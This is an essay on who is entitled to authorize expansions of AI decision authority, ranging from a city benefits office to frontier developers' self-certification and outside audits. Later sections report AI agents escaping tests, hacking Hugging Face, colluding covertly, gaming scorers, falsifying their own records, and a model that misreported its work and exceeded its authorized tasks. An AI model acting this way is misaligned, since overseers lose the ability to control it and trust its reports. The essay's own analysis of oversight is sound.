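# Who is entitled to authorize expansions of AI decision authority

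## What is an expansion of AI decision authority, and what could entitle someone to approve it?

An AI system has decision authority when people recognize its right to settle a matter without a person deciding it first. Organizations already use software, with varying amounts of human checking, to screen job applicants, price insurance and assess claims for public benefits. Any step that gives a system more of this authority is an expansion. The approver is the person or body that authorizes the step and so permits the system to use its new authority. Developers, users, employers, regulators, military departments and legislatures all act as approvers in some settings. What entitles them to do so is a question of legitimacy, which is what makes an approval rightful for the people subject to it, beyond being legal or producing good results.

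### A benefits office

Suppose a city benefits office buys a system that reads claims for housing support and recommends an answer, but a caseworker makes the decision. After a good year, the office lets the system grant simple claims on its own, where the documents match and the sum is small. Later it lets the system refuse claims too, without a caseworker reviewing them first. Finally, it has the system work out from past cases which circumstances should count as need and apply those criteria to everyone.

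Each change is an expansion, but some are more serious than others. Granting simple claims removes a human check, but a wrong payment costs the office little, and the office can usually recover the money. Refusing claims is a new kind of decision with higher stakes, because a family may be evicted before anyone hears its appeal, and a late payment does not reverse the eviction. Setting the criteria affects more people, since one mistaken criterion applies to every claimant and also affects people who read the rules and never apply. An expansion can therefore add a new kind of decision, remove a check, raise the stakes, make results harder to reverse, or affect more people. An approver who agreed to "automated claims processing" in the first year may have had only one of these in mind.

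The political scientist Eva Erman, interviewed in *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?* from the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm, describes a sliding scale from legislation down to administrative decisions. She finds it very difficult to see how AI could legislate in a democratically legitimate way. The office's last step is much closer to legislation on this scale than its other steps are.

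Decision authority can shift to an AI system even at the advising stage. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an old distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions. A caseworker who handles ninety files a day, each with a recommendation, will mostly sign. Authority has then shifted without anyone approving it, and the only approval left to examine is the original decision to buy the system.

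### Ability, permission and rightful authority

The benefits system has rightful authority to decide claims only if someone entitled to give it that authority has done so. It may lack that authority even if it can assess claims accurately and the office's settings permit it to issue decisions.

Permissions can be a poor guide even to an organization's ordinary practice. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) offers a constructed example of a company that sets up an AI agent to pre-approve discount requests, using the roles in its records. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director, but it has no means of recognizing the colleague on whom everyone really relies for the decision, who has no formal authority in the system at all. The agent complies with written policy and has lost touch with how the company decides. (Informal practice is no proof of rightful authority either. The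 colleague may have no business deciding discounts.)

Certifying a system is also different from authorizing it. Certifying it means stating that it meets a standard, which is a finding of fact. Suppose a testing firm finds that the benefits system wrongly refuses 2% of eligible claimants, while caseworkers wrongly refuse 4%. Even if the finding is correct, it leaves open whether 2% is tolerable if the errors fall on people who seldom appeal, whether software should refuse anyone housing support, and who is entitled to decide these questions.

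The better error rate does not settle who is entitled to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of an excellent investor whose friend spends on impulse. The investor cares about the friend and would manage the friend's money much better, but still has no right to take over those decisions. The example supports a distinction between who may hold a power, how they must use it, and what they may use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency are relevant to how a power is used, and expertise is relevant to both how it is used and what it is used for. A system could do well on all of these, and it would still be an open question whether it may hold the power. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", a phrase that *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits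 of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI systems in government.

Some philosophers disagree and hold that the right to exercise power comes from exercising it well. Their best example is a patient choosing between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for reasons nobody understands. Most patients would take the second. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, replies that medicine is unusual because trials can measure whether the treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. Granting simple claims is fairly close to the medical case, because someone can check the documents afterwards. Setting the criteria for claims is not, because no trial can establish what ought to count as need, and an office under budget pressure saves money on each refusal. Competence therefore gives an approver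 a better reason to agree to some expansions than to others, but it never determines who the approver should be.

Public acceptance does not entitle anyone to approve an expansion of AI decision authority either. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out, and that people grow reluctant to question institutions that have become part of daily life.

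A harder question is when automation needs new approval. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that many organizations already hold legitimate powers, such as a company's power to hire and fire under national law, and need no further approval to use them. They require new legitimation when the parties or the power changes. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for pretrial detention, which gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. They are answering Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks that AI used inside an already coercive system raises no new demand for legitimacy. He seems wrong about COMPAS, because it gave a private firm a role in the decisions. But Stone and Mittelstadt's test is loose, since they count a "substantially different" way of deciding as a changed power, and a critic could say that of nearly any automation. For the benefits office,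 the clearest reason to require new approval is the vendor's role, because once its engineers choose how to treat irregular earnings, people whom no voter or minister appointed are making benefits policy.

### Six grounds for a claim to approve

Developers and employers tend to argue that they may decide what a system does because they own or control it. Control matters in practice, since whoever runs a system can also limit it or switch it off. But owning a system gives no right over the people whose cases it decides. Lazar describes ordinary corporate power as held "by our leave", meaning that the political community licenses it and the company does not represent anybody.

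Consent is a better basis for authority, because a person who agrees to a decision-maker has used her freedom rather than lost it. But she needs information and a reasonable alternative, and the housing claimant has neither, since there is only one office and she cannot find out how its system works. Stone and Mittelstadt add that consent works least well for poor and marginalized people, who have the fewest alternatives, and would reserve it for low-stakes uses. Consent can also affect people who did not give it. Lazar says, about people who share data that reveals things about others, that we have no authority to impose the burdens of our consent on other people.

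Expertise counts toward entitlement because specialists notice failures that others miss. It has the same weakness as in the example of the friend's finances, and people have long disputed how far elected bodies should defer to specialists.

Liability for harm is a less familiar ground for being entitled to approve an expansion. Someone who must pay for the damage has a reason to examine the expansion carefully before approving it, and anyone harmed has someone to pursue afterwards. Erman makes the related point that a human somewhere in the chain must be accountable for a wrong decision. But agreeing to pay for harm doesn't entitle someone to risk causing it. A rich enough company could treat damages as a fee, and money can't restore the year the evicted family lost.

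A legal mandate ties the approval to voters without asking them to settle technical questions. Stone and Mittelstadt use insurance as the model. Legislation and regulators fix who may sell it, how much capital a seller needs and what discrimination is unlawful, and insurers then set each premium within those limits. The weakness is that the mandate may be old or vague, written when nobody imagined a machine refusing claims, and it is only as good as the democracy behind it. They concede that no real democracy gives citizens equal influence, and they treat legitimacy as a matter of degree for that reason. (Whether a particular automated decision needs its own statute is a question for each country's law.)

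Being affected is the last of the six grounds, and the only one that a claimant can always invoke against the office. It covers people whom contracts and statutes overlook, but it may also cover far too many people.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

In its modern form, the all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to an ancient maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political theorist Robert Goodin gives it the widest reading, arguing that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that *possibly* affects them.

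The word "possibly" avoids circularity. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes, so nobody can identify the people actually affected in time to draw up the electorate. But counting everyone possibly affected makes the electorate very large. A proposal to let the benefits system refuse claims might affect claimants and their children, caseworkers, landlords, taxpayers, and residents of other cities whose councils may copy it. Applied to other decisions, the same reasoning gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that under this reading the principle cannot serve its original purpose of setting the boundaries of an electorate.

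One reply is to weight votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine a rule that gives a person more voting weight the more a decision affects her interests compared with everyone else's. This would help the claimants, who are badly outnumbered once every taxpayer counts as affected, but whoever measured the stakes would hold a good deal of power. A rival principle gives a say only to people subject to the rules. This makes it clearer who is included, but Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the principle has serious difficulties of its own and needs the all-affected principle alongside it.

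Fung and Gray, however, count more than voting as influence. They include the right to speak at a council meeting, union representation, and a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire" that signals a need to investigate when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. The objection about numbers does not defeat this use, because the principle can show that the office left claimants out even if it cannot determine how many votes each should have had.

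### What makes an approval legitimate

Lazar sets three conditions for exercising power over others. Procedural legitimacy requires that power stay within set limits and follow public rules, applied consistently and with due process, and that people can contest decisions and replace those who break the rules. Proper authority requires that the people subject to the power have authorized whoever holds it, usually through democratic processes. Publicity requires that a reasonably competent member of the community be able to find out whether the other two conditions are met.

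Lazar defends publicity with an example in which a town deputizes a thousand special constables to fine people for littering, but a computer picks them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper. The constable cannot show that he has any authority, and Lazar thinks the attempt to give him some has failed. A benefits system that began refusing claims under an unpublished agreement would be in much the same position. Lazar wants an audit trail that runs from each decision, through whoever authorized it, back to the public. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) adds that the chain has to end in a human decision-maker, because a chain that ends in an algorithm does not trace the decision to any person.

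In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz starts from a different puzzle, which is how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. On his "service conception," an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgment. For example, a claimant has good reason to want a system that reads her documents correctly, but she can't test one herself. If a regulator can, she does better to rely on its verdict than on her own guess. The conception also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself. That is plausibly true of reading documents correctly, but not of deciding what a city owes to people without homes.

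On Raz's account, an approver whom nobody chose could still have authority. Lazar would deny this, and the two disagree most sharply over expert regulators. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Rost observes a more practical limit, which is that people must be able to judge the authority's record. They can do this for a regulator with decades of similar approvals, but not for the first body to approve a new kind of system, so Raz's account gives the weakest support to approvers of the most novel expansions.

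### Five tests for an approver

Five tests help to judge an approver's claim, whatever its ground: whether the approver knows enough, bears the consequences, can refuse the expansion, can revoke it later, and is accountable to those affected. Most approvers will pass only some of these tests, and those only partly.

Someone knows enough to approve an expansion if they know what the system will decide, how it fails and whom its failures affect, even if they couldn't build it themselves. A manager who has only the vendor's overall accuracy figure doesn't know these things, so their authorization is uninformed. Lazar compares uninformed authorization to uninformed consent and doubts that either has much moral effect.

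Bearing the consequences matters because an approver who gets the savings but isn't harmed by the errors will approve too readily. For example, the benefits office saves on salaries while a family it wrongly refuses loses its flat. This test alone would give the decision to claimants, who may know little about the system, so it has to be combined with the test of knowledge.

An approver also has to be able to refuse. A claimant who has to tick a box to get her rent paid has not meaningfully approved anything. The office itself can also lose the ability to refuse, if it has cut staff in anticipation of the expansion and has nobody left to read the files.

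The same point applies to revoking authority after it has been granted. Rost notes that legislatures can delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* holds that a decision that prevents later challenge is not fully legitimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes delegation alone from permanent human disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. For a benefits office to take refusal decisions back from an AI system, it must keep enough trained caseworkers to make them.

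For the last test, Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's division of accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. The office could meet all three by publishing its error rates, sending its manager to explain them to the city council, and accepting that the council may replace the manager or end the contract. But the vendor whose engineers decided how to count irregular earnings answers only to the office, and a claimant cannot question or dismiss the vendor.

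## Should a developer be able to approve its own system?

The vendor that sold the benefits office its system may have built it on a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. If so, someone at that company decided that the model was fit for wide use before the office decided anything. Self-certification means that the maker of a system judges whether it meets the standard for release or wider use. Frontier developers do this, and they also write the standard, run the tests and authorize the release.

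Releasing a model can greatly expand AI decision authority, because recent models act as well as advise. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to work directly inside software instead of only recommending a person's next step. Customers choose which tasks to hand over, but the developer's training largely determines when the model stops to ask the customer.

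### How a developer approves a release

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under the policy, Anthropic first sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then tests what its models can do and how they behave. Its specialists write a Risk Report on the threats, the evidence, the protections and the remaining risk, including whether the benefits justify that risk, and other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. Finally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment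 to allow based on it.

These reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving such deployment decisions.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could overrule these two executives, but they normally hear about a decision afterwards. The Trust elects board members, and Anthropic designed it to have no financial interest in the company. Both bodies must approve a Risk Report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust, and could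 presumably replace a chief executive whose decisions it disliked, but by then the model may be on sale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the same two people in charge, though the Trust may now request an external review and must approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sets High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under that wording, OpenAI can get a second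 opinion but doesn't need anyone's agreement to release a model, whereas Anthropic states when its board has to vote.

Governments have begun to regulate these procedures. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) pointed to rules in California, New York and the European Union that require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Requiring a company to publish its procedure still leaves the decision with the company.

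### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

Written thresholds constrain a company only if it can tell when a model has crossed one. After two and a half years, Anthropic described its own as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because testing could not settle whether some models had crossed them. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In doubtful cases the company applied the stricter protections, but an outsider with the same evidence could not have shown that a less cautious choice broke the rules.

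A company can also change the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May it has covered models that could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to recruit. A model might give significant help without replacing such a specialist, so the new threshold looks harder to reach. Anthropic (2026) says the revision was meant to track the threat more closely. An independent regulator might have made the same change for the same reason, but here the public has to rely on the explanation of the company whose products are subject to the threshold.

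In a much smaller case, Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was trivial, but few regulated firms can give themselves more time after missing a deadline.

### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company then paused certain training for two weeks. By 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its new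 monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A company that revises the standard while its own product nears the limit has an obvious credibility problem, even if the revision makes the rules stricter.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments,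 it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Part of the evidence came from tests of whether the model could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI runs further filters behind the model's own refusals, so the other 8.5% does not measure how often a real attacker would succeed. But by judging all these layers together to be good enough, OpenAI decided how much risk was acceptable on behalf of the people whose computers would be the targets.

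The rollout began two days later. OpenAI opened the most advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had warned its safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks.

OpenAI showed real restraint by publicly putting its most serious label on its own product, delaying the release by some weeks and selling a version that refuses work some customers want. This restraint affected when and in what form the model came out, but whether it came out at all depended on OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because in tests with tempting shortcuts it never tried to attack the surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra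 release over safety concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, later found Astra *more* likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulation, which tamper with software that other people will install. Both results could be correct, since they concern different situations. A developer that chooses its own tests can sincerely report good behavior in the situations it thought of while missing problems in others.

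### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, in effect taking decision authority that nobody had given it.

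The model had improved in one respect, since it was less likely to stop before finishing a hard task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A company interested only in sales might have put more weight on the agent's ability to push through obstacles.

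This is better evidence of self-restraint than the Astra release. OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes it as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. But the decision doesn't fully test the conflict of interest. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms the customer who pays for it, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back, and it had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people. GPT-6 Astra was closer to that case, and OpenAI released it with restrictions.

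### What the developer gains and what others may lose

A developer that bears only part of the possible loss from a release can gain by taking risks that wouldn't be worth taking if it bore the whole loss. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion but carries some chance of a $100 billion loss, of which the developer would bear $5 billion and other people would bear the rest. The developer expects to gain from the release as long as the chance of the loss is below 20%, which is its gain divided by the part of the loss it bears. If it had to bear the whole loss, the limit would be 1%.

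| Chance of the loss | Expected result for the developer | Expected result for everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +$0.975 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 5% | +$0.75 billion | −$4 billion |
| 10% | +$0.5 billion | −$9 billion |
| 20% | 0 | −$19 billion |

If the risk is between 1% and 20%, the developer can expect to gain from the release, but everyone taken together can expect to lose. An honest developer can test thoroughly, estimate the risk correctly and still release the system.

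The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out several things that restrain companies, including reputation. If a disaster would also cost the developer $10 billion in lost customers, its limit falls from 20% to about 6.7%. Liability has a similar effect because it raises the developer's share of the loss, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Lawsuits might also be impossible after the most severe harms that concern Anthropic's framework, which are on the scale of existential threats. The model also leaves out conscience, which would lead some executives to refuse to gamble with other people's lives, however large the profit.

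The model also counts the developer's profit as the only benefit, which is unfair to developers. If users gained a further $4 billion from the release, the limit for everyone together would rise to 5%. If they gained $19 billion, it would rise to 20%, the same as the developer's own limit, and if they gained more than that, the developer would be too cautious. The developer's limit is right when its share of the possible loss equals its share of the benefit. So the calculation does not prove that developers release too much, because that depends on how gains and losses fall on other people. Self-certification gives those people no part in the decision.

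The chance of disaster is also an estimate, and the developer supplies it. When OpenAI and Anthropic made such estimates in August 2026, both were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted. If test results are as ambiguous as Anthropic found its biological ones to be, an honest employee could defend quite different estimates, and the company gains more from the lower ones.

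### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Competition adds a further problem. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and this commitment did not depend on what competitors did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did allow temporary measures to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" while the company prepared the required protections. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment with narrower ones.

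Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections fall short of theirs. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, where a commitment to stop would matter most. Such a race may also be the usual situation, since leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

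The company justified the change by saying that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but any competing developer can use it. Suppose two companies have equivalent models, and the release of either would bring a 10% chance of the same $100 billion loss. If each expects the other to release, each can truthfully argue that its own release adds little risk. If both release, they together accept an expected loss of $10 billion for gains of $2 billion.

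Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk. This is sensible because it brings in people with less to gain when that argument is made. It doesn't solve the problem, since a conscientious trustee faces the same competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that under the new arrangement, Anthropic could report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high "even if it decides to proceed". Such a report would be useful to governments, but it would not protect anyone unless a government acted on it.

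After dropping the pledge, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November 2026 it moved the start of training for its next frontier model to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports a delay of at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it. (Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in general releases instead.) The company had recently listed its shares, which were up 8% according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, so investors do not always punish caution. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders less protection than a promise, because the company can end it at any time without breaking its word.

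### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know their models better than anyone else. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen the answers to a test, it could build and run a new test within weeks, with access to the model's reasoning and to versions without the usual safeguards. A government office would struggle to do the same. The developer also runs the computers, so it can act directly and stop a model faster than most regulators can withdraw anything. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

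A developer can also refuse what a customer or a state demands. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei lists Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon among the costly decisions the company made on principle. If only governments could approve expansions, a government that wanted a dangerous one could approve it for itself. A developer with the power to refuse would make that harder.

OpenAI's knowledge and control have been less complete in practice than this argument assumes. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face hack until a week after it happened, although it had access to the relevant facts. On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about two and a half hours, Mint reported. The Control Room may fix that,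 but it can't undo an attack that has already succeeded or give OpenAI control over a stolen model. OpenAI did learn from both incidents and tighten its procedures, which counts in its favor.

The power to refuse has a different weakness, which is that a developer can use it against a reasonable demand from an elected government as well as an abusive one. More importantly, self-certification lets a developer both hold back a model and release one, and the power to refuse supports only the first. A refusal usually costs the developer money, so when OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 is not safe enough, outsiders have good reason to believe it. When it says that GPT-6 Astra is safe enough, the statement may be just as honest, but it is also what the company would want to be true. A mistaken refusal deprives people of a product for a while, whereas a mistaken release can harm people who never agreed to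 the risk and may not be able to reverse the damage.

Of the five tests for an approver, a developer does fairly well on knowledge and the ability to refuse and revoke, at least while it keeps control of the model. It does badly on bearing the consequences and being accountable to those affected. This is a good reason to give it a veto, but not to make it the only approver.

Developers have partly conceded that they should not approve their own systems. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers are adequate. According to Mathur, Amodei has since proposed that regulators should be able to block commercial releases as well as internal training and use. Either the regulator or Anthropic could then stop a release that the other would allow.

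## Can outside evaluators and auditors supply the independence a developer lacks?

An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests or audits a system and gains nothing from its approval. How much an evaluator helps with a developer's conflict of interest depends on the evaluator's job, and "third-party review" can mean at least four jobs with very different powers.

### Testing, auditing, licensing and investigating

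At the benefits office, a tester would run the system on a thousand old claims and report how many it wrongly refuses. An auditor would check whether the office follows its own rules, such as having a caseworker reread every tenth refusal. A licensing body would decide whether the office may switch the system on. After a family had lost its flat, an investigator would work out what went wrong.

Only the developer can give testers access to an unreleased frontier model, so it normally chooses them and sets their terms, whether or not it pays them. Nobody is obliged to act on their findings. For example, the UK's AISI got a worrying result for GPT-6 Astra but could not oblige OpenAI to do anything about it.

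A company usually chooses and pays its auditor too, although a statute can force it to hire one and give the auditor access to its files. A company that fails an audit may face a fine, but it can keep selling the model. A licensing body has far more power. A legislature creates it, taxes or application fees fund it, applicants have to show it what it asks for, and they can't turn the system on until the licensing body approves. Amodei's proposal that regulators should be able to block releases would give them this power over frontier models.

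Auditing and testing are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes developers look better than they are. If a company's rules are weak, an auditor can truthfully report that the company followed all of them even though a tester finds its model dangerous.

### What three outsiders found at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI then gave access to three outside researchers, who reported their unusually detailed investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

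OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together to find ways to trick the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

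The most worrying finding for an approver is that the agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false entries. These were small trials that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt's shorter account of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the source of the transcripts. But outside investigators rely on such records as heavily as the developer does, so independence from the company would not protect them from a forged transcript.

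The researchers had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and then pointed out gaps in it, and OpenAI twice invited them back with more material, for six days in all. In the extra time they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organized much of the work. Until the third visit they had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

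### How independent was the inquiry?

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their experiments. OpenAI set the scope. According to Greenblatt, the agreement covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned remedies were adequate. The scope also excluded agents' use of unapproved message boards in training, which had been happening since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

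These omissions are serious because an approver would need to know about the safeguards before agreeing to the next release. Six days after the report came out on 26 August, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough. The outsiders who knew most about the company's worst incident had not been asked about safeguards.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand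 by their substantive conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", arguing that OpenAI could end the arrangement or not invite these researchers next time. The objection is too strong for this report, which embarrasses OpenAI and describes its own weaknesses, but it seems right about the arrangement. The investigation depended on the goodwill of the company being investigated, and the next company may have less goodwill or more to hide.

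The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants a stronger arrangement, in which independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and can run the models involved and analyze their training data. It also reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

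### Promises to let outsiders in

Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company instead of visiting for a single test or after an accident. The confusion over PHASEONE is a good argument for this, and someone watching the training runs since May might have noticed the message boards before July. But embedded evaluators rely on the company for building access and data, and they get to know the people whose work they may need to criticize. Unless they can also publish without the company's permission, the company can learn from their criticism but the public may never hear it.

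Anthropic's own policy requires outside review in a narrower case. According to GovAI, an independent third party will review a Risk Report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". Whether the review happens therefore depends partly on Anthropic's own judgment.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, between President Trump and leading AI companies, provides for an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking the law, though doing so would break a public promise and could harm the company.

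The federal government also plans to review models itself. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 with a 30-day review period, after a draft proposing 90 days met resistance from industry. The article describes the order's aim as giving the government visibility into powerful models before their public release. That visibility is useful, but it falls well short of the power to refuse a release.

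### The audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may restrict copying and even note-taking.

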